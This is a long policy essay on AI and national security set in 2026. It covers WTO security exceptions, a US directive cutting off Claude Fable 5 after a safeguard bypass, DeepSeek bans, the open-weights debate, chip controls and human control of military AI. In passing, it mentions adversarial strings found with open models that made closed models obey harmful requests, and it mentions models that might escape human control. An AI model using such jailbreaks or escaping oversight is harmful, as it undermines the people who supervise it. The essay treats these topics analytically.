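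But an appeal to national security can still fail. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but could not see how refusing to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated Qatari sports channels protected Saudi security.

### Steel and labels

The first Trump administration cited national security for its tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, but both measures failed at an earlier step. A WTO panel (2022) considered evidence that worldwide overcapacity was a serious concern, but did not find an emergency in international relations. According to the Japanese legal scholar 小林 (Kobayashi), in *米国－通商拡大法232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*, the panel required something at least comparable in gravity to war.

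The second measure made importers label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese, after Beijing imposed a security law on the territory. Another WTO panel defined an emergency as "a breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations between states or other international actors, so it considered only how far events in Hong Kong had damaged those relations. The panel found that many governments were deeply concerned but that the situation had not reached the "requisite gravity", the South China Morning Post reported. The European Union had told the panel that there were significant signs of an emergency, so even governments that accept review disagree about how grave an emergency must be.

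The definition also fits AI poorly. A government might restrict a model because criminals could use it to rob banks, or because the model might escape control, even when its relations with other states are good. It would then have to rely on the treaties' general exceptions, which cover matters such as human life and public order and have stricter conditions.

### The American position

The United States rejected both rulings. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2022) argues from the text of the GATT that "nothing" in it prevents a state from taking "any action" it considers necessary. The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) adds that such litigation is futile because no state will withdraw a measure it believes essential to its security. It calls for members to adopt an interpretation under which a panel would only note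 that a state had invoked the exception.

Some evidence supports the practical argument, though much of it comes from the United States itself. After the labelling ruling, a spokesman said Washington did "not intend to remove the marking requirement", according to The Spokesman-Review. But the proposal would protect every other government too. China could call its curbs on rare earths a security measure, and no panel could question that claim.

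American negotiators saw this danger when they helped draft the clause in 1947. According to a history that the Russian panel cites, their delegation was divided, and one member thought it "far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to let countries escape it under a pretext of security. The delegation voted in favor of some review.

The Biden administration had proposed a similar interpretation in 2024, but one that let countries seek compensation. A country hurt by a security measure could bring a "non-violation" claim to restore the balance of trade benefits, without having to show that anyone broke a rule. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the Trump administration still supports this. The Biden proposal would be a useful compromise, because a country that invoked security could have to compensate those it hurt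 even if no judge could examine the threat.

### Appeals to an empty court

The United States appealed the steel rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because Washington blocks appointments to it. The appeal put the rulings on hold indefinitely, according to Mondaq's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*. In June 2026 the United States blocked appointments for the 98th time, despite a request from 130 WTO members, as Kanth (2026) reports in *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*.

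The European Union, China and others have set up an interim arrangement for appeals among themselves, but the United States isn't part of it. Reform is unlikely soon. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) describes members as still debating how to discuss reform, with their next ministerial conference due in 2028.

### China's complaint about chips

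China requested WTO consultations over the American chip controls on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings. *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022) reports that China accused the United States of "over-stretching" export controls and over-generalising the concept of national security. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the case as pending. China appears never to have requested a panel, which is the next step. It would gain little from winning, because Washington could leave the ruling unresolved by appealing, and a strict ruling might later count against China's own export controls.

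If a panel heard the case, the emergency heading would probably not help the United States. Xi and Trump met twice in the autumn of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a near-breakdown in relations. The military heading is more promising, since it requires no emergency and covers goods that supply armed forces "indirectly". A judge who thought any advanced chip in China could end up serving the army might accept the controls as a whole. Another might accept them for military suppliers but not for a company that makes shopping assistants. No WTO panel has settled how broadly to read the military heading, because states have so far relied on the emergency one.

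### Downloads and hosted services

Chips are goods, so the GATT clearly covers them. AI models are much harder to classify. WTO members have argued since 1998 about whether a download is a good, a service or something else. They had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, but that moratorium has lapsed, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. A duty set as a percentage of the price would be zero on a free model anyway. It also isn't obvious that any cross-border trade takes place when an engineer in Chicago downloads GLM-5.3 from an American website.

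A hosted AI service fits the GATS better. In 2005 the Appellate Body applied that treaty to American bans on foreign gambling websites. But a country's main promises on services, to admit foreign suppliers and treat them as well as its own, apply only to the sectors it has listed. China made its list when it joined the WTO in 2001. In 2009 the Appellate Body held that China's promise on distributing sound recordings covered music sold online, so an old promise can cover new technology. China's promises are fairly generous on data processing but much narrower on online information services. A case about ChatGPT could therefore depend on whether a chatbot counts as data processing or as an online information service.

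The GATS also protects foreign suppliers better than foreign customers and, unlike the GATT, has no general ban on export restrictions. The GATS would probably not help an accountant in Nairobi who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June. Most WTO rules on market access also don't apply to what a government buys for its own use. A separate agreement covers such purchases, but China hasn't joined it.

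Trade law therefore has little bearing on the June directive or the removal of DeepSeek from federal agencies, whether the security case for them is good or bad.

### What the word "security" does

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde examine what happens when someone calls a subject a security matter. In their account, a person with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, and that ordinary procedures are too slow to deal with it. If the audience accepts this, the government can do things that would otherwise be unacceptable, such as acting in secret or skipping a vote. They call this process securitisation. They generally prefer to leave problems to ordinary politics, where opponents can question the drawbacks of a policy.

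Before the June directive, for example, the quality of Fable's safeguards was mainly for Anthropic, its customers and outside researchers to debate. Once Commerce treated it as a matter of national security, it could settle the question with a private letter. It hardly had to persuade the public, because Congress had already accepted the case for such powers when it passed the export-control law in 2018.

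Xi's warning in Shanghai about losing control of AI is a claim of the same kind, though he objected to other countries' security claims in the same speech.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde don't try to decide whether a threat is real, so their theory can't show that an appeal to national security is overstretched. A government is sometimes right to skip debate, for example when a missile is already in the air. The theory also works less well where there was already little open debate, as with China's blocking of foreign websites. But it gives a reason to check which ordinary procedures a government has suspended and whether they will return.

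### Six questions

Together, these sources suggest six questions to ask of any security measure:

1. Has the government said what the threat is, in enough detail for an outsider to understand it?
2. Would the measure plausibly reduce that threat?
3. How much does it restrict that has nothing to do with the threat?
4. Would a milder measure work nearly as well?
5. Can someone independent review it?
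6. Does it expire unless the government renews it?

The first two questions follow the Russian panel. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* points out that the security exception limits when a state may act but not how, so the third and fourth questions go beyond it. Judges do look for milder measures under the general exceptions. China lost part of a case over imported books and films in 2009 because it could have censored them itself without reserving the import business for state companies. The questions about review and expiry come from the concern that emergency powers outlast emergencies. The GATS duty to report when a measure ends reflects the same concern, though it does not require states to set an end date.

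Several bad answers suggest that the government was careless or wanted something other than security, though a single bad answer doesn't prove that a measure is overstretched.

### The June directive

Lutnick's letter didn't explain the threat. Officials' later account was specific enough, but it came after the ban.

The link is plausible, since people without access to a model can't use it to hack a bank. Lutnick's decision to draw the line at nationality is harder to defend. It makes sense if the danger is foreign intelligence services, but not if it is criminals, who can be American. The order also covered harmless uses and citizens of allied countries. Milder measures were available, such as suspending hacking-related requests or limiting the ban to certain countries. Customers had very little chance of getting a court to review the order, which had no end date.

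Officials had to act before they knew how serious the bypass was, which may excuse a crude order for the first weekend. It also counts in their favor that they lifted the last restrictions after 18 days. But urgency doesn't explain why the government gave no reasons in the two weeks after that weekend. Before the ban ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models. The government may have been using the ban to bargain, but the promise alone doesn't prove it.

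### DeepSeek on government devices

The American order that removes DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies is much better justified. The fear that officials' questions will end up in China is understandable, and banning the company's app directly reduces that risk. Private citizens can still use DeepSeek. The 2018 law behind the order lets the company respond and challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The order has no fixed end date, but the law requires officials to review such orders every year.

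The ban's weak point is its breadth, because it also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, even when they run on an isolated server that can't send data out. A cautious judge would still accept the ban because the weights might contain hidden behaviour. Another judge would allow such products after testing, at least for harmless work such as summarising public documents. They might also disagree about whether to name one Chinese company or set a standard for all suppliers.

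Given these answers, the order isn't overstretched, despite the Chinese ministry's objection. By the same reasoning, China is justified in keeping ChatGPT off its own ministries' computers. Its restriction on Micron's chips is harder to defend because it applied beyond government offices and China published no evidence for it.

### ChatGPT in China

China's block on ChatGPT applies to the whole public. The Chinese government has never published a detailed account of the threat it poses. The government could plausibly argue that users might send sensitive data to an American company, and that they might read or spread material the Communist Party considers subversive. Blocking the service would reduce both risks.

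But the block also stops a student from getting help with algebra. The government could instead offer foreign companies the same tests and filing process as Chinese ones, and require them to keep Chinese users' data in China. OpenAI might still stay away, but that would be its own choice. The block has no end date and no realistic prospect of independent review.

The deepest disagreement would be over whose security counts. The Russian panel included public order at home among essential security interests and left states considerable freedom to define them. A deferential judge could therefore accept that China is entitled to protect its political system. Another judge would say that sparing a ruling party from criticism protects the party and not the population. In a trade case, China would also struggle to show an emergency. It would probably turn instead to the GATS exception for public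 order, which requires a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society.

Even the deferential judge should find the block far too broad. Chinese officials could object, with some justification, that questions about independent courts favour Western legal systems, but the United States did badly on the same questions in June.

### Threats that a government can't reveal

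Any such checklist faces the objection that the best evidence is often secret. If officials had published everything they knew about the bypass in Fable, they might have taught criminals how to use it. An intelligence agency that revealed how it knew about a Chinese backdoor would probably lose its source. The GATT lets a state withhold such information, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a government has a strong case or none.

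Secrecy mostly affects the first two questions. Officials can keep a flaw secret and still set an end date, let harmless uses continue, or name the kind of damage they fear. They will sometimes need a broad measure for a reason they can't disclose, but they can at least limit how long the measure lasts.

Judges can also see some evidence in private. In 2014 an American appeals court ruled on a government order that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, sell its wind farms. The court held that the government could withhold classified evidence from Ralls but had to show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Britain allows security-cleared lawyers to challenge secret evidence on behalf of people who can't see it. Both methods put some pressure on officials to have a real case.

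Closed hearings do less to persuade foreigners, who have little reason to trust another country's judges to weigh secret evidence. The Chinese government won't accept a closed American hearing as proof that DeepSeek is dangerous, just as the US government wouldn't accept a closed Chinese hearing about Micron.

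## Does restricting AI or opening it do more for safety?

Even if China and the United States trusted each other's evidence about a dangerous model, they would still have to decide whether restricting it would make people safer. A developer can restrict a model by keeping its weights private, and a government can deny foreigners chips or access to a closed model. An argument for one of these measures may not support the others.

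### The case for restriction

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that an open release can't be undone, but a developer that waits can still publish later. The developer also can't know beforehand everything the model could do, because users will retrain it and connect it to tools that don't exist yet. If the model might cause extreme harm, waiting too long is a safer mistake than releasing too early. Seger and colleagues conclude that some highly capable models should stay closed "at least initially", and that publishing them may become safe once society is better prepared.

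This argument's most important unstated premise is that other people can't get the same ability while the developer keeps its weights private. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) why they usually can. The best model costs more to build each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Something that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip in a couple of years. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. If she is right, a developer that withholds its weights can delay the spread of an ability but not prevent it. That delay is still a good reason to withhold the first model that reaches a dangerous level, but a poor reason once several models have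 reached it.

A second argument is that rivals and criminals gain from open models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, treat these two groups differently. They think American companies can't realistically keep their weights from a superpower's spies, and that trying would drive away the many Chinese researchers those companies employ. They expect superpowers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. They consider terrorists harder to deter, so they want governments to keep dangerous AI from them by tracking chips, guarding weights and requiring safeguards. They think that publishing weights that could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction may be far worse than letting a rival superpower steal them. They propose an international ban on publishing models with the skill of an expert virologist.

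The argument assumes that some people want to cause mass harm, that they mainly lack skill, and that an open model would supply it. The claim about skill is crucial, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and in a 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. A bioterrorist also needs materials, equipment and practical experience. Governments can restrict the materials and have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, and these defences work whether or not the terrorist used AI.

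This reply works well for biology but poorly for hacking, where the attacker needs little besides a computer. Running a model is also much cheaper than training it. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost at least $1.7 million to train, but at most six cents to answer a 750-word prompt. Anyone who downloads such a model avoids the training cost. But a software company can often fix a flaw within days, while a vaccine against a new virus takes much longer. A ban on open models with expert virology skills could therefore be worthwhile even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about most terrorists.

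The South Korean bank breaches show a limit of restricting only the best models. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee cite public reports that a DeepSeek model powered the attacker's tool. If those reports are right, the attacker didn't need GLM-5.3, the open model that is best at hacking.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives a different reason for caution, the need to keep control of the AI itself. In a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, some safety work may be possible only when the system is almost finished. Suppose that work takes six months. A developer with a long lead can stop to do it, but one with close rivals would be overtaken by someone less careful. A safe system might also run more slowly than an unsafe one, and only a developer with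 a lead could accept the delay. Bostrom was writing about published research and code, but publishing a model's weights also helps rivals catch up.

Open models now trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months at hacking. If the gap were the same for general ability, a developer that was four months ahead and stopped for six would restart two months behind. A longer lead would help only if the leader used it for safety, and there is little reason to count on that. American developers race each other, so a longer lead over Moonshot doesn't give Anthropic room to stop if OpenAI carries on.

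Being behind can also make AI developers hurry. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that Beijing sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu of Huawei suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they too could feel the risks. Bostrom notes that developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race.

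The last argument for restriction is that delay gives defenders time to prepare, and here Toner partly agrees with the people she criticises. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a frontier model first shows a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. In that time, power companies could rework their security, software firms could build the newest models into defensive products, and health services could stockpile protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting who develops and has access to AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also prevents good uses. Toner supports short delays because they lengthen the buffer, but she opposes trying to stop the spread permanently.

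Delaying a model's release achieves little unless someone uses the time to prepare. Anthropic's partners used their early access to Claude Mythos Preview, but a rural hospital that had never heard of the model gained nothing until someone else repaired its software. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They explain that governments haven't done so because it requires legislators, several agencies and thousands of schools, hospitals and utilities to act together, whereas a government can restrict one company with a single order.

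They call such an order "extraordinary" to the extent that it responds to harm nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who didn't cause the danger, and bypasses normal procedures. The June directive against Anthropic, issued the month after their essay, did all three. By their own account, the government therefore needed stronger reasons than usual, though the directive may still have been right. Toner warns her own side that if AI improves fast enough, or several dangers arrive together, no achievable buffer may be long enough.

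### The case for openness

Bostrom argues that a developer can deceive itself more easily about how safe its model is than about how capable it is, because a model that can't do its job soon disappoints its users. Outsiders could correct this bias, since if researchers everywhere can study the weights, some will find faults that the developer missed or preferred not to look for. Outsiders may also care more about safety, which benefits everyone, than about making somebody else's product more powerful.

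This argument depends on researchers needing public weights, but they don't always need them. Seger and colleagues suggest "structured access", in which a developer lets researchers and auditors test or examine a model without giving it to everyone. Government institutes already test closed models this way. But the developer usually chooses the researchers. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get access than those who study defence. If a law required developers to admit qualified critics, the case for publishing weights would be much weaker.

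Studying open-weight models can also reveal weaknesses in other models. Researchers used two open models, Vicuna and LLaMA-2, to generate strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. Seger and colleagues note that the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The research revealed the weakness to the public as well as to the companies.

Defenders also need tools that won't refuse to help them, as Hugging Face discovered when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models. Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers, programs that feed software strange inputs until it breaks, as an encouraging precedent. Anyone has been able to download fuzzers for years, and they find flaws on a scale no person could match. But they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems and have access to their internals.

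For this to happen with AI, defenders must repair flaws faster than attackers use them. Seger and colleagues borrow a list of relevant conditions from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. Publication favours defenders when:

- attackers would probably have got the tool anyway;
- defenders can understand and apply it;
- many outsiders will help to find solutions;
- those solutions work well;
- they reach users cheaply.

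The maker of a web browser can write a repair and send it to most users automatically. A hospital scanner with ten-year-old software is harder to fix, because the manufacturer may no longer write repairs and the hospital may be afraid to install them. An open model that finds flaws in both will probably make the browser safer and the scanner more dangerous. Giving vetted defenders a closed model would help the browser's maker about as much. The scanner would still go unrepaired, but some of the people who might attack it wouldn't have the model.

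Openness also spreads power. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questioned in his interview with Hall whether a few companies should hold the most powerful systems. According to Bostrom, the same worry was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI, which now keeps its best models closed. Narayanan and Kapoor rank those who can control AI from most to least centralised: governments, model developers, application developers, organisations that use the systems, and individual users. Supporters of nonproliferation want control to be as centralised as possible, while supporters of resilience usually want it as decentralised as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that concentrated control creates single points of failure, like the Windows monoculture that let computer worms spread widely in the 2000s.

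Bostrom replies that sharing the software makes whatever remains scarce more important. If everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power, usually those who are already rich and powerful. Whether openness spreads power therefore depends on how evenly chips are distributed, and they are distributed very unevenly. China is short of them, and most countries have far fewer.

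Open release can also produce a monoculture, as Bostrom foresaw. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Just Security, 2026) supports open release and cites the more than 200,000 models that developers have built on Alibaba's Qwen family as a sign of China's success. A fault in one of the original Qwen models could survive in many of the models built on it.

The benefit of open models is clearer for poorer countries. Just Security's contributor points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a frontier model, and that many can't afford to depend entirely on closed ones. A Kenyan university can adapt an open model to Swahili and Kenyan law without asking permission, but it needs hardware, electricity and engineers. If it rents the hardware abroad, it depends on a foreign company again. Poorer countries may also suffer more from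 criminals who use the same model, because they tend to have fewer security specialists and older software.

The argument works only if the university has no other way to get what it needs. A cheap closed service would be enough for many purposes, such as summarising reports, but not if the university wanted to change the model itself or be sure of still having it next year.

That last concern leads to the argument that the events of June 2026 strengthened most. Users of a closed model depend on a supplier whose government may order it to stop. When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, customers in allied countries lost access as completely as anyone in China. A bank in Nairobi with its own copy of an open model would not have been affected by a letter from Washington. Nobody can take back such a copy, which protects the bank but also makes releasing an open model dangerous.

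Open weights protect the bank from suddenly losing its model, but the value of this independence depends on how long an old copy stays useful. A model that answers customers' letters may work well for years, while one that looks for break-ins could be out of date in months because attackers will have newer models. The bank will then need a newer version, which nobody has promised it.

### Have chip controls slowed Chinese developers?

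The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022, so there is some evidence of the effects of such controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls failed and may have backfired. They argue that three years of tightening restrictions narrowed the gap between American and Chinese models by pushing China towards a cheaper, self-sufficient industry, whose models it then gave away.

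The gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed, at least in the British tests of hacking ability. *Kimi K3 sparks new 'DeepSeek moment,' reshaping AI's winners and losers* (Yang, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model matched leading American ones on several important tasks at a fraction of the cost. But nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls, and it might have closed the gap completely.

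The shortage also appears to hurt. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, so many people signed up that the company ran short of computing power and had to suspend new subscriptions (DIGITIMES, *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap*, 2026). Within two weeks it was reportedly seeking more of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips for a much larger successor (Chen, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, 2026), which suggests it had not found a good substitute for them.

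DIGITIMES attributes K3 to months of work on the model's design and training methods, which gives some support to the idea that scarcity encourages efficiency. But American developers also want efficient models, so Moonshot would probably have done part of this work anyway. The controls were meant to limit what China can build, but they may also have unintentionally made Chinese models more widely available, since a shortage of chips is one reason for Chinese companies to publish their weights.

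The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres could matter more. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to those data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose each major model is four months behind the frontier at release and the frontier advances at a steady pace. Going from a release every six months to one every twelve would then increase the newest model's average lag from seven months to ten, giving defenders about three more months.

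Ahmed (2026) similarly reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. These are forecasts, and the first assumes a complete loss of access that hasn't happened. Moonshot can also improve a model between major releases, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and other Chinese developers will publish models in the meantime.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is late. Chips may be the cause, but AI models run late for many reasons. Constantin also cites a Reuters report that Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access to theirs. If the report is right, a company that blocks distillation of its models mainly sends the copier to a competitor, unless its competitors block distillation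 too.

Whether the controls have succeeded depends on their goal, and Toner told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little agreement" about what that was. They have so far failed to keep China from building models near the frontier. They have probably made that work somewhat slower and more expensive, though nobody can say how many months of delay they have caused.

Export controls do little to prevent misuse. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the moving frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. Training a frontier model can take hundreds of thousands of chips, which a government has some chance of tracking. A criminal who wants GLM-5.3's present ability needs only a few, and a government can't use export rules to find eight chips in a basement. Hendrycks and his co-authors rightly point out that the correlation between computing power and AI performance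 is above 95%, but any given level of performance still gets cheaper over time.

### Did the June directive drive customers to open models?

The market seemed to respond to the directive within days. On 13 June, the day after the directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it, and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

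Graylin and Rosenwasser, who list these events, say none of them was a coincidence. That can be true of the advertising, and perhaps of the exact dates, but not of the models. Both Z.ai, which built GLM-5.2, and Rio's engineers must have started work before they heard of the directive. The announcements show what sellers thought would worry buyers, but not how many buyers switched. Anthropic had restored the service by 1 July, but a customer who decided in June never to rely on one American supplier again might not act on that decision until a contract ends in 2027.

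Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite figures from the marketplace OpenRouter. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. This is a remarkable rise, but it is easy to read too much into it:

- The 61% refers only to the top models. If those carried half of all traffic, the Chinese share of the whole could be as low as 31%.
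- OpenRouter doesn't see people who use ChatGPT directly or companies that buy from Anthropic. It attracts developers who like to compare models and prices, and they are the people most likely to try a cheap new one.
- The figures count tokens, not users or money. An agent that reads a million tokens of computer code counts as much as 2,000 people who each use 500 tokens on a question. Cheap models attract this kind of bulk work.
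- The figures also leave out copies that people run on their own machines, so they miss some use of open models too.

The starting point also matters, because in late 2024 DeepSeek had not yet released the model that made it famous. Graylin and Rosenwasser published their figures on 1 July, less than three weeks after the directive, so most of the rise must have come earlier. Price and quality explain the rise better. The OpenRouter figures do show that developers will readily use Chinese models when nobody stops them. An American ban on publishing weights would therefore probably send many developers to Chinese models, as Just Security's contributor predicts, without removing any dangerous models from the internet.

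### When safety and openness conflict

For most AI models, safety and openness don't really conflict. If existing open models can already do every dangerous thing a new model can, keeping the new one closed protects almost nobody and takes a good deal away from its users.

For hacking, the conflict between restricting AI and opening it lasts months, not forever. The first model with a new ability to attack software should stay closed while defenders use it to fix vulnerable software. By then, other developers will have matched it, and each further month of restriction will protect less. Supporters of restriction and of openness should then want the same things, such as faster updates and help for hospitals that can't afford a security team. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* expects the contest over hacking to look more like fraud prevention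 than nuclear nonproliferation. Banks spend heavily to keep fraud at a bearable level but don't expect to abolish it.

With biological weapons the conflict could last much longer, because one successful attack might kill thousands of people or more, and defences take years to build. But the conflict affects few legitimate users, since those like the bank in Nairobi don't need expert knowledge of virology. A developer can leave most of that knowledge out of an open model and offer it to vetted scientists through a closed one. This makes the ban Hendrycks and his co-authors propose one of the more promising restrictions, provided China joins, since Chinese companies publish the best open models.

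The hardest cases are models that might escape human control. Toner limits her argument to misuse. She doubts that people could adapt to machines more capable than themselves the way they have adapted to criminals with new tools. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautious support for open releases, but concede that these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They think policymakers should be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. China's regulators have begun to raise the question too. Thorbecke reports that version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that might exceed human control.

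The conflict also depends on what a developer opens, and when. Bostrom finds openness about safety methods clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and generally welcomes openness about a company's goals and how it is run. Neither kind of openness requires publishing model weights. A developer can let outsiders test a model before launch, then offer it only as a closed service for a while, when mistakes are still easy to correct.

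A developer has to choose between restricting and opening a model before it publishes the weights, because restrictions achieve very little afterwards. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release in which a developer must demonstrate more safety before it opens more of a model. But they find no commonly adopted standard for deciding how much to open, so each company applies its own. Once the weights are public, governments have to rely on resilience. In one analysis, RAND, an American research organisation, argues that resilience becomes more important as the risks of AI become more severe and widespread.

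Bostrom considered a compromise in which developers share freely while AI is fairly harmless and stop before it becomes dangerous. This would keep many of the early benefits, but a developer that reserves the right to stop can't credibly promise to share its most powerful models. The bank in Nairobi could rely on its current copy without knowing whether it would get the next one.

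## What have governments agreed on human control and on shared access to AI?

No government has guaranteed that the bank in Nairobi will be able to get its next AI model. Governments have promised one another more about weapons than about access to AI, and their clearest promise concerns nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) by CCTV News, China's state broadcaster.

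The Lima statement requires a human to make the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it doesn't cover the information behind that decision. If an AI system mistook a satellite launch for a missile attack, and a president with ten minutes to respond ordered a strike, the requirement would still be met. The United States had gone further in its 2022 nuclear policy, which kept a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as for carrying it out. Britain and France made a similar promise that year.

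Neither China nor the United States can check whether the other keeps its promise. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't tell from outside how much of a warning came from software, and neither country would let a rival read its code. Both will probably keep the promise anyway, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, isn't part of the agreement.

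### The Shenzhen understanding

Two years later, Trump and Xi apparently extended the idea to other military action. After they met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

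China's wording is much more general. In Xinhua's Russian-language account of the meeting, Xi said the two countries should step up contacts, prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. He didn't mention armed forces in that sentence. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work.

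Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should take part in "any" military decision AI makes, then spoke only of launching major operations. The narrower version would allow software to choose every target in a campaign of a thousand drone strikes, as long as a general launched the campaign. Remarks in an interview may be less precise than a treaty, but no treaty has been published.

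A human can also easily be "involved" without controlling much. In September, CNN reported that a chatbot used by a US intelligence analyst had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. According to CCTV News' account of that report, American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the intelligence and discovered that AI had helped to produce it. People were involved throughout, including the analyst who passed on the mistake. The officer's recheck prevented the boarding, but Bessent's description doesn't require such a check, and boarding a single ship might not count as a major operation anyway.

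### Weapons that choose their own targets

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot. For example, a ship's defensive gun may fire at incoming missiles by itself, since no sailor could approve each shot in time. The captain exercises judgement by deciding when to switch it on. Senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

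How much judgement is "appropriate" depends on who is in charge. CCTV News reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy in early 2026 calling for an "AI-first" military.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They have not agreed on a treaty about autonomous weapons. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any member can block a text. In the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, 166 countries voted in December 2024 for further talks, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The United States supported that resolution but opposed a similar one in November 2025.

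China has said that it favours a ban, but much depends on what it would ban. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that:

- is lethal;
- has no human intervention at any point in its task;
- can't be stopped once it has started;
- kills indiscriminately;
- learns and changes in ways people didn't expect.

If a weapon has to meet all five conditions, an army could escape the ban by adding an off switch.

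A ban would also be hard to verify, because a software update could let a drone attack without waiting for approval, without changing how it looks to an inspector. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. For each attack, an army would keep a sealed record of who approved it and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the record. Any change to the record would produce a different hash. If another country later accused the army of letting a machine decide, the army could show investigators the record for that attack, and they could check it against the published hash. This would reveal later tampering without exposing the army's other operations. It wouldn't show whether the officer who approved the attack had understood it, or whether someone had falsified the record from the beginning.

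### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who may set limits on military AI. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, officials designated it a supply-chain risk, a step they had normally taken only against foreign suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

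The US government has a reasonable argument. Congress and the courts decide what American forces may do, and nobody elected Anthropic's managers. A commander also can't rely on software whose maker might object during an operation.

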